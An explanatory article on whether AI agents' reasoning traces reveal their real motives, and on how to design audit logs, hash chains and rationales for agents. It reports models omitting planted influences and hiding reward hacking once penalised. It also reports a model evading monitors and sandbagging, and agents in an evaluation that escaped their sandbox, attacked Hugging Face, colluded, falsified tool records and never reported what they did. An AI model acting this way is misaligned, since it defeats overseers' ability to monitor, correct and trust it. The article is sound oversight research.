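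The study recommends structured interviews for this reason. That seems sensible, but the second account isn't necessarily a better memory than the first, since asking about authorisation invites an answer about it. The more self-critical account may fit the log better, and the investigator should check it against the log.

Models tend to accept blame readily. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to judge an author's age from their writing. The researchers then gave them the right answer and asked for their reasoning. Models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the explanations depended heavily on the model. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, and Grok 4.5 mentioned it in 5 of 113. The study concludes that such explanations are better treated as plausible writing than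 as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

A further experiment suggests that having the trace may not be enough for a model to say why it acted. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein normally appears on almost every version of that list. The researchers planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that told it to leave him out, either for a mild reason (pseudoscientists had misused his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). The models usually complied, and the researchers then asked them why Einstein was missing.

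| Model | Admitted the mild reason | Admitted the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise they mostly made up respectable reasons, such as wanting a wider range of scientific fields.

The standard templates for these models remove old reasoning by the time of the second question, and a model that had lost the planted sentence could hardly report it. But the models could probably still read the sentence, at least much of the time, and often left it out anyway. In one recorded answer, the model described a crude, emotional instruction in its private thinking, which it couldn't have guessed. Qwen3-235B's 71% would also be very hard to reach by guessing.

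The rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues counted an answer only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also seem to have asked the question about every list, although 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still included the item after the mild instruction. A model that disowns a sentence about hating humans may also be behaving as its developers intended, since it didn't write that sentence. The mild reasons are a better guide to what an agent would do with its own reasoning. Even with those, two of the three models gave the real reason in well under half of cases.

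### The comparison that would settle it

These studies each cover part of the question. A direct test would collect three explanations of each action a model had taken: one from the same model with its original trace in context, one from that model without the trace, and one from a different model given only the visible conversation. Graders who didn't know the source of each explanation would compare it with the original trace, which records the stated reason but may not fully account for the real one.

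| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same model does much better with its trace | Pruning makes explanations less accurate |
| The same model does no better with its trace | The model doesn't use or doesn't report its old reasoning, so auditors should read the trace themselves |
| Without the trace, the same model matches the other model | Its explanation is a reconstruction that any capable reader could make |
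| Without the trace, the same model beats the other model | It has some useful knowledge of its own habits |

No published study appears to have run all three conditions. Mayne and colleagues come closest, but they scored explanations by how well they predicted later answers and did not compare them with a reasoning trace.

The test should include many actions like the deletion of payment-retry, where the visible record fits more than one reason. If the reason is obvious from the conversation, everyone scores well and the test shows nothing. The researchers should also report the score a model would get by always giving the most common reason. Graders should mark "I can't tell from this record" separately from a wrong answer, or the test will favour models that guess.

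To report why it acted, the model must also have chosen the action. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which the model had to explain an answer fixed in advance. When the model would have answered differently, it had no decision of its own to report and was justifying someone else's choice.

Researchers must be able to read the traces to run this test, so outsiders would have to use open-weight models such as gpt-oss. The test puts old reasoning back into the conversation, and those models may not have been trained on histories like that. OpenAI and Anthropic can each read their own models' traces, so either could run a fairer version on models that normally keep their reasoning.

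On current evidence, the reasoning trace would probably help a lot in explaining ambiguous actions but little in explaining obvious ones. Without it, the original model would probably explain its actions only slightly better than an outsider could.

### People misreport their reasons too

People are often wrong about themselves, so it may seem unfair to expect a model to explain why it acted. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws a parallel with work by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people give plausible but mistaken reasons for preferring one item to another. People with certain brain injuries do this more dramatically, and they believe their explanations.

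The closest human parallel to a pruned model may be a split-brain patient, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how the hemisphere that controls language will explain an action the other hemisphere started, although it never had access to the cause. A model without line 5 is in a similar position when it explains the deletion.

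The parallel is a good reason to be sceptical of explanations from both people and models, but it's a poor defence of pruning. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were wrong about influences they had never noticed, whereas the branch agent wrote down that it couldn't confirm the merge. A person who had consciously taken that risk an hour earlier would normally remember doing so.

An investigator can also question a model in ways that are impossible with a human witness. They can ask many copies of the agent the same question, which none of them has heard before, and see whether the answers agree. If the company or the provider still has line 5 in a form the model can read, the investigator can restore it and ask again.

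## How much does a kept trace reveal about why an agent acted?

A reader can usually learn more about an agent's reasons from its reasoning trace than from its actions, but the trace may leave out the reason that mattered most. How much it reveals depends on the model, its training and the task. At least one leading model's traces reveal less than its predecessor's did.

The case for keeping traces rests on three claims:

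1. A trace contains information about why the agent acted.
2. Nobody could get that information from the agent's actions alone.
3. Someone who needs the trace later can still find it and read it.

All three hold in the branch example, as long as the company keeps line 5 in a log it can read. But real traces don't always show the agent's reasons as clearly as this invented one does.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

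A trace is faithful if its written steps match the process that produced the model's output. This is roughly the definition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Researchers can't easily read that process, so they look for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated steps. For example, a model might answer yes to two questions that can't both be answered yes, and give a different argument each time.

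*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the trace to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. The monitor may be a person or another model.

Suppose training had given the branch agent such a strong tendency to finish jobs that it would have deleted payment-retry regardless of when the branch was last changed. Line 5 would be unfaithful, because the four-month gap would have made no difference to the decision. But it would still be very useful to a monitor, because it shows that the agent couldn't confirm the merge and was going to delete the branch anyway.

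If line 5 had read only "Delete the three branches", it would have been accurate, but a monitor would have learned nothing about the merge status. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work which found that real models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors. The size of this problem varied sharply between model families.

An auditor needs a monitorable trace to tell whether the agent noticed the missing status, and a faithful one to tell what would have stopped the deletion. The auditor can't establish that the trace is faithful by reading alone. They would have to rerun the job with a more recent date in line 4 and see whether the agent still deleted the branch.

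### How often do models admit to using a hint?

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested faithfulness by planting hints. The researchers gave a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

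Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For one kind of hint, which told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The researchers also trained models in settings where a planted cheat earned a high score. The models learned to use the cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2% of their traces.

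These figures are strong evidence against treating a trace as a complete list of influences. A hint may have decided the model's answer even if the trace doesn't mention it.

But a hint is unusually easy to use without writing anything down, because the model only has to pick a different letter. In a long job, the model has to work out many steps, and its own text is the main place where it can store intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitors have the best chance of catching harmful plans that are too complicated for a model to carry out without writing them down.

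That is a position paper by about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it relies on argument and other people's experiments. Gizmodo sums up its view of traces as valuable but "fragile". Traces could stop being useful if developers trained models differently or built models that do more of their reasoning without text.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* makes the same distinction, calling for incriminating reasoning in the trace only when the harmful action requires reasoning. The guess about payment-retry took a single inference, so a capable model could easily have made it without writing line 5. If that line had been missing, the auditor couldn't have concluded that the agent overlooked the status.

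### What does a reader miss without the trace?

OpenAI compared the two kinds of reader directly in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Its researchers had found a reasoning model cheating on coding tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. They asked GPT-4o to spot the cheating, first from the model's actions and outputs alone and then with its reasoning as well.

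For two common types of cheating, GPT-4o caught 60% of cases when it read only the agent's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning trace.

The actions alone still revealed most of the cheating, because a reader can often recognise cheating in the code. The trace should matter more in cases like payment-retry, where a careless agent and a reckless one run the same command.

A later set of OpenAI evaluations, by Guan and colleagues (2025), covers more kinds of question. They also found that monitors did substantially better with the trace than with only actions and final answers. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, describes three types. Each has an equivalent in the branch example:

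| Type of evaluation | What the monitor tries to work out | Branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something added to the prompt influenced the model | Did the date of the last change affect the decision? |
| Process | Which method the model used, such as which theorems it applied | Did the agent check the merge status or infer it? |
| Outcome property | Whether the answer will have some property, such as hiding missing information | Will the agent report that the status was unavailable? |

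*The First Few Tokens Matter* uses a version in which the monitor sees the trace but not the final answer. This is a hard test of the trace, and it is close to what an auditor would want for an outcome property. A monitor that reads line 5 has good reason to doubt a claim like the one in line 8 before the agent makes it.

More recent evidence comes from looped language models, which pass their internal values through the same layers several times for each token they write. An ordinary model does this only once, so a looped model can do more work without writing more text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors did much worse with only the final answers than with the reasoning. It also reports that, on some tasks, extra loops lowered the monitors' performance more when they had only the answers.

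Examples from one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, suggest why, though the paper presents them as illustrations, not a representative sample. The researchers put a cue in the prompt and asked the model to explain its answer briefly. As the number of loops increased from four to six to eight, the final answer sometimes got shorter and no longer explained its connection to the cue, though the reasoning still did. The branch agent's visible answer similarly left out its guess.

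### GPT-6 Astra reveals less

Results from 2025 may overstate how much the newest models' traces reveal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes avoided detection while carrying out sabotage tasks.

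OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It infers from this that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that complicated plans are harder to keep out of a trace.

OpenAI also says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But its standard monitorability evaluations also show a decrease, according to a passage from the system card, OpenAI's longer safety document for the model, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage, which says monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. So an agent may now leave a less useful trace even when nobody has asked it to hide anything.

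Astra is also better at controlling its trace. Researchers measure this by asking a model to add something to its reasoning, write it in a certain style or keep something out of it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controllability, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models with more control over their traces aren't always harder to monitor, though that control could let them hide more. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across 12 models, and the relationship depended on which kinds of control and monitoring it measured. With so few models, a few unusual ones can change the result a lot.

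Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's architecture, which uses a form of looping, also alarmed several safety experts. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They weren't necessarily claiming that looping had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. The results from looped models above are somewhat reassuring because the reasoning held up better than the answers, but Ouro is tiny compared with Astra.

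OpenAI says that Astra is also better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flagging system relies partly on traces, some of that drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

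OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools. It also says its results show that auditing a model requires methods besides reading its reasoning. Customers are in a worse position to audit the model, because OpenAI gives them only summaries and encrypted copies of the trace.

### Why grading a trace can make it less informative

Developers train reasoning models partly by scoring their work and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer wants to discourage reckless deletions, so it has an automated grader read each trace and take points off for lines like "I can't confirm that payment-retry was merged. Delete it with the others". The model can avoid the penalty in two ways:

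- It can stop deleting branches that it can't confirm.
- It can delete them without writing down that it couldn't confirm them.

The grader gives both the same score. The second may be easier to learn because the model keeps any reward for finishing the job quickly.

In a 2025 study of cheating on coding tasks, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model cheated somewhat less at first. With further training, it kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it, so the monitor that read its reasoning, which had caught 95% of the common cheats, became much less useful.

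For this reason, OpenAI avoids letting automated graders score its models' reasoning during training, though METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says only that OpenAI "tries to avoid" training on chains of thought. A grader can still score the final answer or the actions.

That protection doesn't cover everything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds of training that can weaken the link between a trace and what the model does. One is compression, which means training a model to reason in fewer words. A shorter version of line 5 might keep "Delete payment-retry" and omit the doubt.

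Anwar and colleagues propose adding a stage of training that strengthens the link. It rewards the model for traces that help predict its output, using a quantity called mutual information:

information in the trace = uncertainty about the output before reading the trace − uncertainty after reading it

Suppose an agent finds a branch with no merge status in each of 100 jobs. It deletes the branch in 80 and asks the user in 20. Without the trace, a reader has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what the agent will do in a given job. A trace that always makes the choice clear removes all of that uncertainty, while one that always reads "Work through the list" removes none.

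In tests on three models with deliberately weakened traces, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose traces were intact.

The measure rewards traces that predict what a model will do, even if they don't give the right reason. An agent that always wrote "This branch is old" before a deletion would score well, even if the branch's age had nothing to do with its choice. The method could therefore improve monitorability without making traces much more faithful. It also applies during training, so it can't restore reasons missing from a trace that a company already has.

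### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

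At first, Hugging Face could study only what the agents had done. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events and worked out how the intruder got in, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report says the two companies made the connection on 20 July by finding the same stolen credentials, server name and outside account in both investigations. This evidence also came from records of actions. Reasoning traces couldn't have helped Hugging Face identify the attacker, because it had no way of knowing whose traces to ask for.

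The traces became important once OpenAI knew which agents to study. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already argued that investigators of such incidents should establish how the agents' reasoning changed over time. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI.

They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could learn about its reasons only from text it had already written.

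### What the traces showed about motive

In late July, before METR's report, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they might not even have considered this cheating. Both were reasonable readings of what the agents had done.

METR used the traces to look more closely. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and label every motive that each agent expressed:

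| Motive expressed in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that scored the test, or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software that they were supposed to attack | 25 |
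| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to pass without a correct solution.

Fortune's account was therefore more incomplete than wrong, since most of the agents were also looking for solutions. To prevent another attack, a developer who thinks the agents wanted answers would hide the answers. If the developer also knew that the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the scorer, they would remove those tasks too.

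The table is imprecise because METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail and the main motives were often ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

The traces were clearer about whether the agents understood that they were breaking the rules. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then justified it: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, but it based this on a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, so there may have been exceptions.

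Traces can also explain why an agent didn't do something. None of the agents told a human about the attack, and their actions can't show whether they had thought of doing so. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases where an agent briefly considered reporting it. Some decided that it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Nearly all the other agents apparently never considered reporting the attack, at least in writing. A developer could use this to decide whether to give agents a way to report problems, train them to use one, or both.

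### When the record of actions is false

In some transcripts, the trace was more reliable than the record of actions. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the recorded tool calls didn't match what had happened. An auditor who read only those tool calls could have believed a command had run when it hadn't.

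The agents discussed these experiments openly in their reasoning. One agent tested a false output and then noted that the test had worked. All the falsified calls that METR found were small tests that were easy to recognise, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

METR also looked for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. It wasn't sure why, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. METR suggested that the agents may not have learned to worry about graders reading their reasoning because OpenAI avoids training on it. If so, keeping graders away from the traces left investigators with better evidence. The agents may instead have assumed the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning because of the published paper about ExploitGym or general knowledge of how scorers work.

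The case doesn't show exactly how much the traces added, because the investigators also had an unusually rich record of actions. The agents had explained many of their aims to each other on the message board. An agent working alone, like the one in the branch example, leaves no such messages, so its trace may be the only written evidence of its motive.

### What was missing from the records

Even with OpenAI's help, the investigators didn't have everything:

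- **Parts of transcripts.** Most had small gaps, often because a reset of an agent's computing environment had wiped recent activity, and some stopped early. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no time for each action. METR had to estimate these from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock.
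- **Other conversations.** Agents also communicated in other places, which the copy of the main board didn't cover.
- **Earlier events.** METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

What METR could find also depended on how OpenAI chose the transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR traced a sample of messages about the attack, it found that most of the agents that wrote them weren't in that set. OpenAI later put the set's coverage at roughly 30%. It then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board, which produced nearly 1,200 transcripts. METR discovered the falsified tool calls only after it received this larger set.

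An auditor who gets only suspicious-looking transcripts could therefore misjudge how common a behaviour was and what kinds of behaviour occurred. The equivalent in the branch example would be reading only the jobs in which a user had complained.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, to protect intellectual property. METR paraphrased others, and it marked parts of the paraphrases as uncertain because it didn't know what the agent had meant. The agents wrote in short fragments, with names and abbreviations from the board, so even a complete trace can be hard to understand without the surrounding conversation.

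### What a summary can lose

The investigators couldn't read the 1,300 transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts and pick out passages, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Some of the summaries were misleading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

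Another analysis reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR knew about these mistakes because it could check the originals. A customer who has only a provider's summary of a trace can't check the original.

These were summaries of whole transcripts, written for an investigation. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic return with each response cover much less text, so they may lose less, and METR's experience doesn't give an error rate for them. But a summariser that adopted the branch agent's point of view might leave out the doubt in line 5 or, worse, report the guess as a confirmed fact.

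A provider could measure how much information summaries leave out by giving one monitor the raw traces and another the summaries, then asking both the same questions about what the agent had done. Outsiders could run a similar test with an open-weight model and their own summariser.

### How long did the traces have to last?

Even a revealing trace is useless if the company has deleted it before anyone knows that something went wrong. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how long that can take. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, and METR began working with the larger set of transcripts on 15 August:

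| Event in 2026 | Date | Days until 20 July | Days until 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a message for other agents | 12 May | 69 | 95 |
| Agents get onto the internet through a software flaw | 26 May | 55 | 81 |
| Agents gain administrator access to an internal service | 26 June | 24 | 50 |
| Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 9 | 35 |
| The attack on Hugging Face ends | 13 July | 7 | 33 |

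Suppose a company ran agents like these and deleted its traces after 30 days, which is how long OpenAI stores response objects for customers by default. On 20 July, it would still have had the traces from the attack but not those from May, when the agents started communicating. By 15 August, it would have lost the traces from the attack too, unless someone had stopped the deletion.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

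If a company with a 30-day limit had suspended deletion at that June alert, it would have kept everything from 28 May onwards. It would already have lost the traces of the agents that left the first messages.

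## What should an agent's log record, and how can a later instance consult it?

Suspending deletion after an alert helps only if the log already contains the right material. For any step an agent took, a reviewer wants to know what the model read, what reason it stated, what it did, and what the harness or provider removed before the next step. Common agent tools record actions fairly well, but several omit the text the model read by default, and some remove the model's reasoning under every setting.

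### One step, field by field

In the branch example, the deletion happens in the agent's second step. The harness sends the instruction, the first reasoning trace and the branch list, and the model replies with line 5 and the command to delete all three branches. If the agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 with summaries turned on, a full record of that step would look like this:

| Field | Content for this step | What it tells a reviewer |
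|---|---|---|
| Identity | Session, step number, start and end times, name of the user | Who asked for the work, and when |
| Exact request | System prompt, list of tools and lines 1 to 4, with line 2 as an encrypted block | What the harness sent |
| Model and settings | Model requested, model that answered, effort level, `display` and clearing settings | Which rules applied to old reasoning |
| Context edits | None requested, none reported | Whether Anthropic cleared anything |
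| Dropped blocks | An empty list | Whether the model missed any reasoning that the harness sent |
| Full response | Encrypted block for line 5, then the command in line 6, with token counts | What the model produced, in order |
| Readable summary | "Checked merge status and decided to delete all three branches" | The reasoning, as far as the customer can read it |
| Approval | Automatic, under the harness's rules | Whether a person agreed to the command |
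| Tool call and result | The command that ran, its time, and line 7 | What actually happened |
| Compaction | None | Whether a summary replaced the history |

The request alone doesn't show what the model read, because Anthropic may clear old thinking after the harness sends it. The clearing report gives the number of turns and tokens removed but doesn't identify the turns. A reviewer can identify them from the `keep` value, because Anthropic clears the oldest thinking first, so the log should include that setting as well as the report. The list of dropped blocks is more precise, since it gives each block's position in the conversation.

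The log should record the list even when it is empty. If the field is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether Anthropic dropped nothing or the harness never asked for the list.

When the provider holds the history, a request may contain only the new message and an identifier, so the company has to save the earlier messages itself. A user's report on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, shows why it shouldn't rely on the provider's copy. After four exchanges, the stored conversation contained all four user messages but only the model's last reply. The same program kept all four replies on GPT-5.2. The missing replies still appeared in OpenAI's dashboard, but the program could no longer retrieve them as part of the conversation. This is one person's test, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it.

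Logging software can also easily lose parts of the response. When Anthropic streams a reply, it sends the encrypted copy of the reasoning as a separate event at the end of the block, so software that saves only text will miss it. Other software converts each response into its own format and discards fields it doesn't recognise.

Two harnesses have each kept only part of the reasoning. Pixir stores the encrypted item, in order, just before the tool call it led to, but discards the readable summary after showing it on screen. Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, held three kinds of reasoning in memory and lost all of them when it reloaded a session. The first version of the fix saved the readable reasoning but left out OpenAI's encrypted items, and the final version saved everything (teknium1, 2026, *feat: persist reasoning across gateway session turns*). Both projects were trying to help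 the model continue its work, but an auditor of a hosted model needs to read the summary and put the encrypted item back into context.

The software that runs the agent's commands should write the tool record, not the agent itself, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified theirs. The log should also record the model's request for a command separately from the command's execution. Anthropic says its compaction library removes a tool call from the history if the call is still waiting for its result when a summary starts, and that Claude issues the call again afterwards if it still needs it. A log of only the model's output could then show two deletion commands without showing whether both ran.

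For each compaction, the company should save the full history before it, the prompt that asked for the summary, the summary, the name of the model that wrote the summary, and the first request that follows. In the branch example, the history before compaction would contain lines 1 to 8 and both reasoning blocks, while the request afterwards might contain only "Removed three merged branches". Developers can also replace Anthropic's default prompt with one that includes "List every action you took without confirmation", which would make the summary more likely to include the guess about payment-retry.

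### How can a company show that nobody changed the log?

In append-only storage, software can add entries but can't change or delete them. The storage system enforces this, so an administrator with enough access may be able to bypass the restriction and change an entry. Hash chaining makes such a change detectable.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's code from its content and the previous entry's code:

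hash of an entry = H(previous entry's hash + this entry's content)

Here is a chain for three entries from the branch example. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which typically have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Branch list: payment-retry, status unavailable | None | a41c |
| 2 | Command: delete payment-retry | a41c | 09f7 |
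| 3 | Answer: "I removed three merged branches" | 09f7 | d2b8 |

Someone who wants to hide the mistake changes entry 1 to "payment-retry, merged". Its hash becomes 7be0, but entry 2 still contains a41c, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate entries 2 and 3, and the last hash would no longer be d2b8.

That only helps if somebody else knows the last hash was d2b8. The company could send the latest hash every hour to its auditor, or to a system that the team running the agent can't change. Someone could still rewrite the entries added since the last hash went out.

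The chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, so entry 3 would pass every check even though it is misleading. The chain also can't reveal a step that the harness never logged, so a reviewer should compare the log with outside records, such as the code-hosting service's list of deleted branches or the provider's bill.

Companies sometimes have to delete personal information from old records. If they store the content separately and chain only its hash, they can delete the content and still verify the rest of the chain. They should add a long random value to each piece of content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content. Otherwise, someone could work out a deleted name by hashing likely names until one matched.

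Anthropic's newest models produce something similar as a side effect. Each thinking block contains a record of the one before it, and Anthropic already checks returned blocks for edits to the conversation. An auditor could use this check to test a company's saved transcript. The company would resend the conversation with `prefix_mismatch_behavior` set to `"drop_block"`, which Anthropic says works from any account, and look for mismatches in the list of dropped blocks. If there are no mismatches, everything before the last thinking block should be unchanged, except that the company could have removed thinking blocks from the start of the history without failing the check.

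Only Anthropic can run this test, and it doesn't cover text after the last thinking block, so someone could rewrite line 8 and the log would still pass if Claude hadn't done any thinking since. After compaction on Anthropic's servers, the test goes back only as far as the latest summary.

### Four ways to keep the agent's reasons

Most customers can't read the raw trace of a hosted model, so they need some other record of why the agent acted. The main choices have different gaps:

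| Record | Who can read it | What it misses | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The operator of an open-weight model, or the provider of a hosted one | Influences that the model didn't write down | A reader may treat it as a full account of the cause |
| Provider's summary | The customer, if summaries were on at the time | Details, including some that decide the case | It can read like the model's own words |
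| Rationale written before the action | The customer, the user and later instances | Doubts that the model leaves out | The model may give a more acceptable reason than the one in its trace |
| Sealed provider storage | Named reviewers, once they meet agreed conditions | Anything the provider didn't store or has deleted | The provider may release an unrepresentative selection |

A rationale is a short explanation that the agent must write before it does something consequential. The harness can enforce this by adding required fields to the tool and refusing to run a command that leaves them blank. For payment-retry, an honest entry might be:

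- **Reason:** No changes for four months, so probably merged.
- **Evidence:** Branch list, status unavailable.
- **Confirmed merged:** No.

The agent writes the rationale anew for a reader, so it shouldn't be mistaken for the trace. A model that wrote line 5 in private could still put "Branch already merged" in the reason field, much as it did in line 8. But the harness can compare the last field with the branch list. If the agent answers "No", the harness can stop and ask the user. If it answers "Yes" when the list shows "unavailable", the harness has caught a false statement before the deletion, whereas a trace first read the following week would be too late to prevent it.

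The rationale also helps the later model, because it is part of the tool call and pruning normally leaves tool calls in place. Anthropic's setting for clearing old tool results also keeps the calls, unless the developer sets `clear_tool_inputs` to true. Developers can list the deletion tool under `exclude_tools` to keep both its calls and its results from being cleared. If a user asks about payment-retry two hours later, the model can read the reason it gave, even if its old thinking is gone.

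Anthropic's progress updates, the short notes that Claude can write before a tool call, are too irregular to rely on as a record. Claude can skip any of them, and Anthropic says Claude writes fewer at higher effort and in long series of tool calls, when a reviewer would most want them. The customer also receives only a summary of each update. With `display` set to `summarized`, nothing distinguishes an update from a summary of private reasoning, so a reviewer could easily confuse a note written for the user with the model's reasoning.

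Sealed storage would let a provider keep the raw trace secret in ordinary use and open it after an incident. The contract would have to specify who can request access, which events count as incidents, how quickly the provider must respond and what the reviewer may publish. OpenAI's arrangement with METR after the Hugging Face attack is the closest precedent, but OpenAI negotiated it during an emergency, and it concerned OpenAI's own agents. No major provider appears to offer sealed storage to ordinary customers.

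A simpler version may be possible, since customers already store the encrypted blocks. The provider could agree to decrypt particular blocks for an approved auditor without keeping its own copy. Because the customer would choose which blocks to submit, the auditor would need the hash chain to check that none were missing.

For an agent on a hosted model, the best available log probably combines a required rationale, the provider's summary and the encrypted block. A reviewer can start with the steps where the rationale and the summary disagree. The operator of an open-weight model should keep the raw trace and also ask for a rationale. The operator could then compare the two over a few hundred actions to measure how often the rationale leaves out a doubt that appears in the trace.

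### Searching the log instead of carrying it

A later instance doesn't need the whole log in its context if it has a tool for searching it:

1. The user asks why the agent deleted payment-retry.
2. The model searches the log for "payment-retry".
3. The harness returns the matching step, with its entry numbers.
4. The model answers from those entries and cites them.

If each lookup returns 500 tokens, three lookups add 1,500 tokens to the context, compared with 114,000 for carrying all the old traces in the earlier example of a 20-message session. A good answer would begin "According to entry 1, the merge status was unavailable", so that the user can check the entry and doesn't mistake the answer for a memory.

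The tool should return whole steps, not just matching lines. In the branch example, a search for "payment-retry" finds the branch list and the command. It misses "Three branches deleted" and "I removed three merged branches" because neither line names the branch. The model would see that the agent requested the deletion, but not whether it succeeded or what the agent told the user.

Hermes Agent has a `session_search` tool that, when called without search words, lists recent sessions with their titles, dates and first messages. This needs no extra model call. The agent can then search particular sessions by keyword. teknium1 says the list leaves out the current session and any that the agent delegated to helpers. That makes sense for finding old work, but an agent relying on the list could miss a deletion that happened earlier in the same conversation or in a helper's session.

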